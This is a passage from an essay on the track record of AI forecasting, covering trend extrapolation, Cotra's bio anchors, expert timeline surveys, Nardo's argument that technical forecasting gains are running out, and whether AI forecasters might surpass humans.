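Todd's first mistake may be an example. In early 2025, it was unclear whether the faster trend would last. Someone who thought both trends were equally likely could reasonably have chosen a number between them. Their forecasts would then all have been too low if the faster trend continued and too high if it ended. A better forecast would have given a range wide enough to cover both possibilities. But uncertainty about the trend becomes a weaker defence each time the faster trend continues and the forecasts are still too low.

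Nobody can yet check forecasts for more distant dates. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation AI would need to match human abilities and how fast the supply was growing, and used these estimates to forecast a date in the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* says that her assumptions held up well but that her date now looks about twenty years too late. Yet in 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert still gave 2050, using a demanding definition and assuming that it happens this century, with a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier and a 25% chance of later than 2065. Short-term results don't show whom to trust on such questions. In the institute's 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks.

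Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that people earned good records in AI forecasting mainly by extending technical trends, and that politics, economics and culture now matter more. The technical predictions in Daniel Kokotajlo's scenario *What 2026 Looks Like* held up, but most of the political ones did not. Epoch's results are similar. The forecasters were close on most benchmarks, but they expected about half the actual revenue and three times the actual public concern about technology.

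No one yet knows how much better forecasters could do. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a 2010 study, coauthored by Daniel Reeves, in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models of sports results and film revenues by only 3% to 6%. Reeves takes this as a sign that both were near a limit. The post argues in reply that leagues deliberately keep their matches hard to predict, for example by capping salaries, and puts the chance that AI forecasters will go well beyond the best people at about 70%. If they do so using the same public information, part of the human error was reducible. Leveling off near the human level would be weaker evidence of a limit, because AI systems trained on human writing may share some of its mistakes.
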